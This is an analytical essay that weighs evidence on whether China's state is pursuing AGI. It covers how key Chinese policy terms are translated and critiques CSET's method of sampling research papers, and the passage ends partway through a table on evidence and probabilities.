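The two characters in ChinaTalk's debate are arguing about whether Chinese leaders are "AGI-pilled", which it defines as believing that AI will probably surpass people at essentially all relevant cognitive work within years rather than decades, and that this justifies enormous investment. Somebody who expects AGI in 2045 and funds research towards it today would not meet that definition. Neither would many of the brain-inspired AI specialists in CSET's 2020 survey, who expected AGI but thought it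 was more than ten years away. The Skeptic therefore has a strong case that China is not sprinting towards AGI, but a much weaker case that it is not funding a slow, cheap search for it.

The dialogue touches on CSET's subject only once. The Believer mentions that local governments are exploring brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning as well as LLMs. The Skeptic replies that their plans are still mostly about health care, city management and self-driving cars, and that AI has a long history of failed research programmes that would have produced AGI had they succeeded. That history is a fair warning about the science, but it has no bearing on what the funders hope for.

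Chan proposes three signs that would show a race had begun. Beijing would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could get, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop laboratories from giving away their best models. In February 2026 Chan saw none of these happening. Beijing has instead balanced chip imports against the interests of Chinese chipmakers.

The third sign has since become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference, found that laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, although according to press reports, Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones. Such limits would not prove a race to AGI, because a government may restrict a valuable technology for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

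All three signs would appear in a race to build AGI with LLMs, but they would miss most of what CSET describes. Research on spiking networks or brain maps does not need 100,000 chips, and it can be funded without seizing a data centre. The absence of a crash programme is therefore strong evidence against Johnson's claim of a top-priority national project built on large models, but only weak evidence against the claims of Hannas and colleagues. Their case, however, then rests on a much smaller effort. The grants they counted for 2018 and 2019 were worth less than $30 million, including the two large ones in Wuhan, and a state that wanted to reach AGI first would presumably spend more.

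Chan does not think the programme could be secret, because Chinese officials and companies use the term AGI openly and several institutes have it in their names. He lists an institute in Chongqing, a new centre at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, and BIGAI. This works as an argument against concealment, but Chan also concedes that the Chinese state runs laboratories whose declared purpose is general AI, which is the best-supported part of CSET's case.

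### Which AGI, and which China

The Chinese policy researcher Zilan Qian thinks people should say what they mean by AGI, and whom they mean by China, before asking whether China takes AGI seriously. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian gives the example of "Way to AGI", an online library run by Chinese AI enthusiasts that has drawn more than two million visitors since 2023. It teaches people to build and sell simple chatbots. Of the 129 foreign sources it recommends, Qian counts three that are explicitly about AGI, and only two of its hundreds of documents discuss the concept.

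Qian's example of hobbyists and bar owners shows how far the term "AGI" has spread among people with no interest in human-level AI. A search for it in Chinese sources will pick up a lot of marketing. The example is poor evidence about ministries, and Qian does not claim otherwise.

Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, whose author has taken part in many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, reports that Chinese academics and companies often mean quite different things by AGI. A company's statements about it may be only the speaker's personal opinion. In a CGTN interview excerpted there, Zhu Songchun complains that most company people who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the word to raise money. His own idea of AGI is an agent called Tong Tong, which began as a simulated infant in a room with a few toys and has progressed to household chores and life in a virtual town.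 Alibaba's and BIGAI's AGI projects are separate and have little in common except the name, so counting them as parts of one effort would be a mistake without further evidence.

Hannas and Chang answered half of this in an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They said that their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, and that both countries are therefore discussing the same goal. Whether that holds for every document is a question of translation. Their finding does not answer Qian's other question, because a professor and a vice-premier could mean the same thing by a word and still have different plans.

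Views on AGI differ within CSET. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), CSET's interim executive director called the concept of AGI "messy and contested" and said that most of her team was not AGI-pilled. Qian's question about China applies equally to CSET, which publishes Hannas and Chang.

### CSET's reply

CSET accepts most of what the critics say about applications, but in its answer to Schmidt and Shanahan it adds that spreading AI can itself be a way of seeking AGI. Leading Chinese scientists, including Zhang Yaqin and Tan Tieniu, regard embodied AI as the most likely route to an early form of AGI, and embodied AI improves through use. On this view, a government that puts AI into everything is also collecting the experience from which general intelligence might emerge. Hannas and colleagues make the same argument about Wuhan, where they think exposing AI to real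 problems helps China move towards general AI.

Like Johnson's argument about the AI+ programme, this refutes the inference that a government that favours applications must be indifferent to AGI. AEI and The Wire China both come close to making that inference.

But if ordinary deployment counts as a route to AGI, as the reply assumes, every delivery robot and automated port becomes part of the pursuit, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI policy that would count against the thesis. Even if the scientists are right that wide deployment could one day produce general intelligence, it would not follow that the officials who paid for the robots were trying to produce it. They have simpler motives. Chan points out that robotics benefits from China's strength in manufacturing, since it shares suppliers with electric cars, phones and batteries.

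### Laboratories that want AGI, ministries that hedge

Qian takes a position between the two camps in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (spring 2026), where she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She thinks it was a mistake to treat DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory that cares about AGI, because company founders, professors and heads of state-backed institutes now say AGI is their aim. But she sees this as a bottom-up movement that senior leaders are only gradually starting to listen to.

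Many of these people roughly agree that AGI will come from a system that takes in images and sound as well as language, builds a model of how the world will respond to its actions, acts through a body, and learns from the result. Zhang Peng, head of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), describes this as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and feeding back what happens. American laboratories put more faith in AI that writes the code for its own successors.

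The agreement is loose. DeepSeek works on mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle several kinds of input, and shows little interest in robots. ByteDance and Tencent have put more into models of the physical world. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation of everything else.

Qian attributes the appeal of embodiment partly to scarcity. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and surrounded by factories, so a theory that values physical experience over computing power suits them. She thinks sincere belief in the theory has grown alongside its convenience. If so, China's interest in other routes to AGI is partly a result of American export controls, and it might fade if the chips became available.

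She also describes how the scientists win official support. State-backed laboratories present work aimed at AGI as a contribution to the AI+ programme, and academics write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing or public data. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. Qian finds the scientists' vocabulary in the newest five-year plan. Similar wording and a single briefing are weak evidence of influence, but according to Zeng, local AI plans became a national plan in the same way in 2017, so a movement from below can become state policy.

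She also warns both critics and believers against relying on statements. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. People in Silicon Valley would describe both as steps towards self-improving AI, but neither organisation used the term. If Chinese laboratories can do such work without describing it that way, neither Chan's argument from official silence nor CSET's from official enthusiasm is strong.

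The pattern of state funding is consistent with hedging. An official who thinks AGI has a modest chance of being built, and doesn't know which route will work, can sensibly put small sums into several, especially when robots and brain-computer interfaces should be useful in factories and hospitals anyway. The industry ministry's odd list, with AGI next to the metaverse, looks like an attempt to cover many possibilities. If so, CSET is partly right about the funding, since some of the money would go to these fields because they might lead to AGI. Hannas and colleagues would like Washington to hedge in roughly the same way.

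But China may be hedging without anyone having planned it. If one body in Beijing decides how much each route receives and moves money when a route disappoints, the hedge is deliberate, and a good part of the claim that China has a strategy holds. If instead the NSFC, two or three ministries and a dozen cities each fund whatever they find promising, the spread is a by-product of the fragmentation that Ding and Zeng describe. Observers abroad would see much the same list of projects in either case.

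## How key Chinese terms are translated, and what changes with the translation

Chinese officials' writings may show intentions that a list of projects can't. Most people in the American debate read these writings in English, so they depend on a translator's choices. Three terms matter most: 通用人工智能, which may or may not mean AGI; 混合, which CSET's analysts connect with blending people and machines; and 自主可控, which they translate as "autonomously controllable".

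### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 literally means "general artificial intelligence". The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 (tongyong) means "general" or "in general use". Chinese speakers apply 通用 to things that serve many purposes, such as a universal charger. The full term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which English speakers usually distinguish. General-purpose AI includes any chatbot that can handle many kinds of task.

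Hannas and Chang told Kuo that Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") as the Chinese name for AGI, the term his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI". Officials who adopted the Chinese term years later may have used it more loosely.

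In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Heide translated this as "general artificial intelligence" in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a June 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heide notes that translators also use "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context, but gives no rule for choosing. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* also used "general artificial intelligence", but then discussed the sentence as apparently the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi. Jiang and Feng wrote "AGI" in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, a *South China Morning Post* report.

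Chinese state newspapers later explained the term but did not settle the question. The definition Heide quotes from *Economic Daily*, "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", does not mention human-level ability. *People's Daily* contrasted general AI with specialised AI that can do only particular tasks, and Chan takes this as a sign that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. Yet the passage Chan quotes also calls it "strong AI", which implies human-level intelligence, and describes it as drawing inferences the way a person does. The passage's example is more modest, a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which today's commercial models do routinely.

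Hannas and Chang consider the question settled. They told Kuo that they base their claim that the two terms are interchangeable on thousands of documents, in which "AGI" often follows the Chinese in brackets. The brackets are good evidence for the texts that have them, because the writer has supplied the translation. But the Politburo's sentence, the title of Beijing's 2023 measures and the 2026 five-year plan's line about exploring paths to 通用人工智能 have no brackets, and these are the kind of texts people argue about. A count of official documents alone would be more useful than a total that may consist largely of scientists' writing. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and expected misunderstandings in both directions.

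CSET's analysts have not been consistent. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues argued that "general" in the Chinese word order describes "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the term has no necessary connection with human minds. From hundreds of documents, they concluded that it meant a search for more broadly capable AI, which might end up less able than people, equally able or more able. They hoped that a rarer term with the English word order, 人工通用智能, would not catch on. In the interview, at least two years later, Hannas and Chang warned against getting "hung up on psycholinguistic nuances", a criticism that applies to the 2022 argument. The interview can be dated to 2024 or later because it is number 488 in its series, and number 422, with Chang alone, is from 2024 (Kuo, *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*).

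In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues used "GAI" instead of "AGI", explaining that people associate "AGI" with emotion, consciousness and other features of living minds that a general AI may not need. They also agreed with Heide's note about the three translations. The same month, CSET's translators chose "general purpose AI" for the interview with Zhu Songchun because Chinese writers usually use the Chinese term for a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. In May, Hannas and colleagues returned to "AGI" in their report on Wuhan.

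The definition hardly changed between January and May, since "GAI" already required human-level ability. The change of label matters more when a report relies on older evidence. The May report cites the 2022 study for China's commitment to "multiple paths to AGI", although that study had rejected the term "AGI" and collected its evidence under a much broader one. That evidence includes a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

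The same thing happened with a funding call. In January 2025 the NSFC invited proposals for 可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法, or "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods". Hannas and colleagues translate the title accurately in an endnote to the Wuhan report, but in the main text they call the document a "guide for AGI research". That label may suit the parts that deal with embodied agents and brain-inspired AI. But nearly everyone in machine learning wants methods that generalise, and a reader of the main text would think the NSFC had advertised an AGI programme. The loose wording matters because the funding claim depends heavily on such calls.

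According to Chan, the State Council's 2017 plan uses the term only once, in the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The grammar is ambiguous, because 通用 can describe either the AI or the models. Chan translates the phrase as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", and Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation (2025), also took it to mean AGI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". (The second "data" is a mistake, since 数学 means "mathematical".) CSET's 2023 study opens with the claim that the plan announced China's intention to create AGI. One item in a list of research topics is weak evidence for that claim, particularly since it may refer to general-purpose models.

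Much of the dispute over the central government's documents is about this word, because the documents are brief and seldom define their terms. "General AI" is the safest English translation because it is as vague as the original. Anyone who thinks a document means AGI has to find support elsewhere in the text. Little of the dispute over statements by scientists and company founders is about the word, because many of them explain what they mean. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, for example, defines AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities.

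### Beijing's 2023 measures, translated twice

In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures titled 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, which show how much can depend on the choice of translation. One section is headed 系统构建大模型等通用人工智能技术体系, which Hannas and colleagues translate in part as "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems". The title and the heading can each be translated into natural English in two ways.

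| | With "AGI" | With "general-purpose AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing | Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of General-Purpose AI in Beijing |
| Section heading | Systematically build a technology system for AGI, including large models | Systematically build a technology system for large models and other general-purpose AI |
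| Research claim | No direct support: the city asks for research but does not show that anyone is doing it | The same |
| Funding claim | Support at city level, mostly for large models as a route to AGI | Little support, apart from one item on "new paths" |
| Strategy claim | No support: a city issued the measures | The same |

"General-purpose AI" fits the section heading better than "AGI". The character 等 after "large models" means "and so on" or "such as", so the city is giving large models as an example of 通用人工智能. Large models existed in 2023, and few people would have said they matched human ability. "AGI" is still a possible translation if the city meant technology that might lead to AGI.

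The section has five items, and the first four are about large models: their algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth calls for "new paths" to 通用人工智能, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Here "AGI" is at least as good a translation as "general-purpose AI", because a call for new paths implies that the technology doesn't exist yet. The city seems to have used the term for an existing technology in the heading and for a future one in the fifth item. Translating it as "AGI" throughout makes the support for chatbots sound like a bid for human-level AI, but the ambition of the fifth item is lost if the translation is always "general-purpose AI".

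That item is the real evidence for CSET's version of the funding claim, whichever translation is used. Even in the milder English, a government body wants research on the brain and on robots because large models may not be the only way to make AI more general. But the other four of the five items are about large models. Heide, who chose the neutral "general artificial intelligence", thought that the Politburo's statement and the Beijing documents showed a clear shift towards the approach of Western companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Chan found the city's use of the term hardly different from ordinary talk about AI. Their readings differ from CSET's mainly in how much weight they give those four items, and a more accurate translation wouldn't resolve that difference.

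### 混合: merging with machines or working with them

混合 (hunhe) means "to mix", and in compounds it often means "hybrid", as in 混合动力, the hybrid power of a petrol-electric car. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2020 of a Chinese effort to merge human and artificial intelligence. In the Wuhan report they translate 混合 as "blend" and say that Chinese state documents make such a blend a primary goal of AI research. Their endnote to that sentence translates the word as "hybrid".

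"Blend" is a legitimate translation. The DigiChina team used "blended", "hybrid and enhanced" and "hybrid enhanced" in different parts of the 2017 plan. The set phrase is 混合增强智能, which usually appears in English as "hybrid-augmented intelligence". The trouble is that, to English readers, "merge" suggests implants and a shared mind, while "hybrid-augmented" suggests a driver and a computer steering the same car.

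Most of the plan's examples are of the second kind, including driving systems with a "human in the loop", online teaching, tools for assessing industrial risk and safety systems for nuclear power. The Chinese wording supports this reading. The original text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), opens with five priorities for AI. One is 人机协同增强智能, "intelligence enhanced by human-machine collaboration", so "a primary goal" means one of five. A 2020 guide for applicants to a national AI research programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, also has five headings. Four closely match the plan's list, and the fifth is 混合增强智能. Officials thus appear to have used "hybrid" and "collaborative" for the same field.

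Hannas and colleagues have strong evidence for a more radical meaning in a 2021 speech by Wu Zhaohui, who later became a vice-minister of science. Wu said that future AI would fuse brain and machine intelligence. He described using brain-computer interaction to join a biological brain with a virtual one, and said this idea was the origin of the plan's "hybrid enhanced intelligence". The plan itself mentions coordination between brains and machines, and calls for hybrid systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". DigiChina's English translation also includes that goal, so CSET's analysts didn't add it.

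Wu seems to have treated the two ideas as separate directions in 2023. National Business Daily headlined its report on his remarks *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). "Merge" describes only brain-computer intelligence well, but most of the plan's examples are about collaboration.

The Wuhan report stretches the word further by applying "blend" to a simulator that models a city's inhabitants, tries to improve their behaviour and learns from them. This is a troubling use of AI, but it doesn't connect anyone's brain to a machine. Little of the dispute over 混合 is about translation, since "blend" is defensible. The research heading covers both driver assistance and brain implants, but the English word suggests only the implants. Neither translation shows that the state wants AGI, because a government could fund either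 kind of work without that aim.

### 自主可控: a machine that controls itself, or technology that China controls

自主 (zizhu) literally means being one's own master, and 可控 (kekong) means "controllable". In May 2021 CASIA, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for 自主可控通用人工智能. Hannas and colleagues translate this as "autonomously controllable AGI", which sounds like a machine that controls itself.

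In Chinese technology policy, 自主 usually refers to China's autonomy, but it can also describe a machine's. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) gives "indigenous innovation" as the usual English for 自主创新 and traces the idea to a long tradition of self-reliance. Zhu Songchun used 思想自主, which CSET's own translators rendered as "independence of thought" in January 2025, to mean that Chinese science should stop following American ideas. But Zhu also requires a general AI to have 自主性, the autonomy to set its own tasks, and the 2017 plan names 自主操控, "autonomous control", as a new feature of AI.

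The second half of the phrase also has a political meaning. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024) reports that Xi has repeatedly spoken of the need to "control key and core technologies in our own hands". The worry is that another country could cut off the supply. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*, a 2006 State Council plan held that core technologies cannot be bought, and that China had to develop them at home to have sovereign control over its economy. *China's resolute tech self-reliance quest*, a 2026 commentary in The Independent (Uganda) on China's new five-year plan, uses the phrase "home-grown, controllable core technologies". Similar wording would suit the Wuhan platform much better than "autonomously controllable".

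The Wuhan report offers some evidence for the political meaning. It quotes a description of CASIA's large model, Zidong Taichu, as a "full-stack domestic" base for general AI. The Chinese term, 全栈国产化, means that every layer of the system is made in China, though not necessarily invented there. According to an essay in China Leadership Monitor, some people understand "indigenous" innovation narrowly, as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, while others include imported technology that Chinese engineers have adapted.

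Of the three terms, this one has the most clearly misleading translation, but it matters least to CSET's argument. Hannas and colleagues don't rely on the idea that the machine controls itself, either in their argument or in their evidence about Wuhan. The correct meaning connects the platform to independence from foreign suppliers, which is undoubtedly a priority for the central leadership. But that priority covers chipmaking machines and parts for aircraft engines and gas turbines as well as AI, so a city could build a general AI platform under this policy without any instruction from Beijing to pursue AGI.

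## What counts of Chinese research papers can and cannot show

Official documents are unclear about what the Chinese state means by general AI. Research papers are more concrete, because scientists have to describe what they built and how they tested it. The CSET team has examined papers three times, in 2020, 2023 and January 2025, to check whether Chinese scientists do the work they talk about. The 2023 study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, has by far the largest collection of the three, with 850 papers. The team has made similar collections for brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI.

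### How CSET collected 850 papers

The method has eight steps. The team:

1. chose Chinese and English search terms to cover the field;
2. ran them on the internet and in databases of journals;
3. discarded papers that an expert judged unsuitable;
4. used details of the remaining papers, such as authors and funding codes, for new searches;
5. merged the results and standardised the names of people and institutions;
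6. assessed the content and quality of the papers;
7. identified the leading people and institutions;
8. drew conclusions about the field and its direction.

The search terms came from a list of "bottlenecks", abilities that AI lacked and that brain-inspired methods or better algorithms might supply. CSET sorted them into twelve categories. Five are mental abilities: memory, perception, awareness, emotion, and "sensemaking", which includes reasoning and common sense. The others are brain-inspired AI, embodiment, brain-like hardware, generative models, pattern-recognition learning, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and applications with a person in the loop. A paper on one of these topics could be counted without being about AGI. Only 61 papers discuss AGI without addressing a specific bottleneck.

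The first searches returned about 500 papers. Many described ordinary machine learning aimed at some human ability. The team kept these and counted them as brain-inspired in effect, quoting Deng Xiaoping's remark that the colour of a cat doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. It excluded pure neuroscience and set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study.

To find more, the team picked out the most promising papers and searched for other work by the same people. A paper earned two points if the study's expert thought it significant, and one point each for appearing in a journal in the top half of the rankings, having money from a national funder, being in the top half for citations, and being in the top half for downloads. A paper needed three points to qualify, so one that the expert thought significant needed only one more. About a third of the papers qualified,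 and searching for their authors' names turned up some 130 more, for a total of 506. The team used the score only to choose which names to search for, not to remove papers from the collection.

The team then looked up leading scientists from CSET's earlier reports, visited the websites of Chinese AI institutes, followed the NSFC's funding codes, and went through several journals and two years of papers from two big international conferences. After removing more papers, it had 850. At most about 380 of these came from the original keyword searches. The team found the rest, more than half, through the later searches and through links from papers it had already chosen.

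CSET recorded three or four authors per paper, which produced a list of some 1,760 Chinese names and 370 Chinese institutions. CSET found papers in all twelve categories, and its main conclusion is that Chinese scientists are working on everything the team regards as a step towards general AI.

CSET also takes the long list of names as a sign of widespread interest. But only 245 of the 1,760 people appear on more than one paper, and the other 86 per cent may include many who wrote one relevant paper in the course of other work. Even people who appear often may work mainly on other subjects. Gao Wen of Peking University is one of ten people with seven or more papers in the collection, but he has published over 1,000 in all, on pattern recognition, computer vision and video coding.

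### Two smaller samples

The 2020 sample was narrower and excluded anything published in English. Hannas and colleagues searched CNKI, the main database of Chinese journals, for articles from 2010 to 2019 on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces, and got about 22,000 hits. They used stricter keywords and manual selection to reduce the brain-inspired group to 561 papers. They then assigned these papers' keywords to ten hard problems, such as episodic memory and planning, and dropped any paper whose keywords were too general to place. That left 352 papers, with some on each of the ten problems.

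This search covered ten years, so it could reveal a trend. The number of brain-inspired papers rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, fell to 80 in 2017 and reached 112 in 2019. Hannas and colleagues took these figures as support for their view that a national effort had begun in 2016. But scientists need time to win a grant, do the work and publish it, so most of the papers that appeared in 2016 must have been under way before a programme launched that year could fund them.

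The total number of Chinese AI papers was also growing. East View's *Rapid Developments in AI Research*, a brochure from a company that sells access to CNKI, counts around 52,000 AI articles in the database from 1983 to 2016 and more than 159,000 from 2016 to 2021. The 2020 report gives no yearly totals for AI as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether brain-inspired work was growing faster than AI research overall.

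The report's own expert, the computational neuroscientist Jennifer Wang, says the more provincial institutes were happy to take the extra money in 2016 and continue the research they had already been doing. She also describes a core of scientists, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai, who were genuinely interested in brain-inspired AI and kept the initiative going. A keyword search would pick up papers from both groups, which is a reason to be careful with labels.

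Hannas and colleagues ran the January 2025 search for another purpose, to find out whether the faults of LLMs were driving Chinese scholars to look for other routes to AGI. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards that combined terms for AGI with terms for LLMs, and found 35 in CSET's database and 43 on the web. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic. The team's expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on the problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

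Zhu Songchun, the best-known Chinese critic of LLMs, wrote or co-wrote at least six of the 24. Three have "brain-inspired" in the title. Several others are about improving LLMs, for instance by fine-tuning them more efficiently, and one discusses how ChatGPT can help with economics research. The list is good evidence that some Chinese researchers study the weaknesses of LLMs, as people who build LLMs normally do. It is much weaker evidence that the field is turning to other approaches.

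### A collection chosen to fit

CSET chose papers for its 2023 collection because it thought they bore on general AI, so their relevance to general AI is not a finding. It left out thousands of others, including routine work on self-driving cars, drones, "safe cities" and teaching. It also passed over a great many papers on recognising faces, gaits and emotions, because it considered the technology old and the motive more political than scientific. These exclusions were sensible if the aim was to find the most advanced work, but they mean the collection can't show how Chinese researchers divide their time between general AI and everything else.

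CSET's twelve categories are also very broad, and include vision, robots and language. According to *The state of global AI research* by ETO, a data project at CSET, computer vision made up 32 per cent of the world's AI articles from 2017 to 2022, robotics 15 per cent and natural language processing 11 per cent. A lenient judge could have included tens of thousands of Chinese papers, while a strict one who wanted detailed models of neurons would have kept only some of the 850. The total mostly reflects how strict the expert was and how long the team kept looking.

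CSET offers its spreadsheet and the papers for inspection, so a second expert could regrade all 850 papers, but outsiders cannot reconstruct which papers the team rejected. A stronger design would have given two experts the same mixture of accepted and rejected papers, with names and countries removed, and reported how often the experts agreed.

Some of the findings may reflect how CSET searched for papers as much as the field itself. The 17 organisations from CSET's 2022 lists that appear in the collection average 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for Chinese institutions in general. The ten most frequent authors were people the team already knew from earlier research. CSET treats both facts as confirmation, but it had searched by name for leading scientists from its earlier reports and had visited the institutes' websites, so these people and places were likely to turn up more often than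 others. CASIA, which ranks second in the collection with 152 papers, publishes two of the English-language journals that the team went through.

The same problem affects any conclusion about funding. Papers received a point for having a national grant, and NSFC codes guided one of the later searches. The collection would therefore contain a large share of state-funded papers even if the state had no special interest in general AI.

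### What the analysts say in its defence

CSET answers much of this in the study itself, explaining that the collection is not meant to represent Chinese AI research in general. Chinese scientists and institutes had said publicly that they were working towards general AI, and the team wanted to know whether their papers supported this. A hand-picked collection is fine for that purpose, because a few good examples are enough to show that such research exists.

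The team found Chinese work in leading international venues and a good deal more in credible Chinese journals, and judged it to be real exploration. If it had found nothing on memory or reasoning, or only papers that repeated slogans, the public statements would have looked empty. The finding is a fair defence of the research claim, and I see no good reply to it.

But the defence does not cover all of the study's conclusions. CSET also concludes that the talent base is broad, that foreign contributions are not the main driver, and that Beijing has the greatest concentration of AGI research. These are claims about proportions, which need a representative sample. CSET says too that the papers substantiate China's pursuit of the "first-mover advantage", but a paper on spiking networks is not evidence of the State Council's aims.

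### Do five Beijing institutions account for 70 per cent?

The finding about Beijing depends on a sum that readers can check:

| Institution | Papers in the collection |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| CASIA | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) | 104 |
| BIGAI | 39 |
| Sum | 587 |

CSET writes that the five institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the collection (587 out of 850 is 69 per cent). That would be correct only if no paper had authors from more than one of the five, and CSET recorded up to two Chinese affiliations for each author, so one paper could count towards several institutions' totals. The totals for the twelve most prolific institutions add up to 883, which is more than the 850 papers in the collection, even without the other 358 Chinese institutions. All 370 institutions average 3.9 papers each,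 which makes about 1,440 entries, or 1.7 per paper.

Overlap is especially likely among these five. CASIA's director, Xu Bo, is also dean of the AI school at UCAS, and CSET describes BIGAI's work as tightly integrated with research at Peking and Tsinghua universities. If every UCAS paper also counted for CASIA and every BIGAI paper for one of the two universities, with no other overlap, the five would account for 444 papers, or 52 per cent. The real share could be higher or lower, but it can't exceed 69 per cent.

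CSET could resolve this by counting each paper once. Another solution is fractional counting, which *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses to compare countries. A paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French adds four-sixths of a paper to the American total and one-sixth each to the Chinese and French totals, so all countries' shares add up to 100 per cent. A cruder method is to divide the 587 by all 1,440 or so entries, which gives about 41 per cent.

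In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues repeated the figure, writing that Beijing-based institutes were on 70 per cent of the papers in the earlier collection. The published totals don't establish that. For their new sample they counted affiliations, 57 from Beijing institutes and 18 from the rest of China, and correctly described the result as 76 per cent of affiliations. That doesn't confirm the earlier figure, because a share of affiliations is different from a share of papers.

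Some concentration in Beijing is probably real. ETO ranks the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA's parent), Tsinghua, UCAS and Peking University among the world's ten largest producers of AI papers. From 2019 to 2024, their totals add up to 14 per cent of China's English-language AI articles and 24 per cent of the most-cited ones, without correcting for papers counted under more than one institution. In CSET's collection, Peking, CASIA, Tsinghua and UCAS add up to 64 per cent, also uncorrected. The gap is large, particularly since ETO's figures include the whole academy and not only CASIA. I suspect both that research of this kind clusters in Beijing much more than other AI research does and that the team's searches favoured Beijing.

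Even a correct share would reveal little about whether these institutions coordinate their work. COGR, an association of American research universities, passes on a similar criticism of congressional reports on scientific ties between the United States and China. Those reports rely heavily on counts of co-authored papers, but a shared byline doesn't show how closely people worked together, and an affiliation may be out of date by the time a paper appears.

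### How much Chinese AI research there is

The 850 papers in CSET's study, which covers 2018 to 2022, are equivalent to about 0.3 per cent of the estimated number of AI articles with Chinese authors from those years. ETO estimates that researchers worldwide released about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and that 25 per cent had Chinese authors, which makes roughly 300,000. Assuming steady growth, about 270,000 of these date from 2018 to 2022.

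The total is uncertain and probably too low. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's figures, explains that the software that identifies AI articles works only on those with an English title or abstract, and that the underlying databases lack many Chinese journals. CSET's 850 papers include some in Chinese, so the true fraction should be smaller.

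Other organisations define AI differently and get very different totals. NCSES, the US government's science statistics office, counts 274,000 AI articles by researchers in China from 2003 to 2022. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *AI Research and Development in the U.S., EU and China* gives 155,487 for 2022 alone. Hung cites earlier work which found that different search strategies find sets of papers that differ greatly in size and content, and that there is no generally agreed definition of AI for this purpose. But the choice of definition makes little difference here. Even if only half of the NCSES articles date from 2018 to 2022, the 850 papers are equal to 0.6 per cent of that half.

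These percentages don't measure how much Chinese research is aimed at AGI, because CSET never tried to collect every eligible paper. They do make the collection less surprising, since a patient team could find several hundred papers on almost any broad AI topic in a country whose researchers publish more than a quarter of a million AI papers in five years.

### No equal search elsewhere

CSET did not look for the same kinds of paper by American or European authors, and says that comparing China's efforts with those of other countries would be useful but was not a goal of the study. ETO estimates that 18 per cent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors. If Americans wrote about the twelve categories as often as Chinese researchers did, the same search would have found about 600 American papers. Nobody knows the real number, but Wang judged in 2020 that Chinese researchers were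 aligned with the rest of the world in the trends they followed and the benchmarks they used, which suggests that the search would have found some American papers.

The lack of a comparable American count matters most for the argument that American AI has become a monoculture. That argument depends on China doing something the United States neglects, which a count of Chinese papers alone can't establish. An American count would also have to separate companies from universities, because the complaint is mainly about companies. An American professor's models of memory in spiking networks are part of American research even if OpenAI and Google ignore them.

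At least one news outlet added the missing comparison. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* reported that the 850 studies put China at the "spearhead" of AGI research compared with the West. It also said 500 of the institutions were in Beijing, although CSET had counted only 370 in all of China.

### What the papers do to the odds

The same papers can be strong evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another, because evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Both claims start at a probability of 20 per cent, and the evidence is that a team of experts, searching hard, finds 850 Chinese papers spread over all twelve categories.

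| Illustration with invented numbers | Research claim: Chinese scientists do this work | Strategy claim: the leadership coordinates it to reach AGI first |
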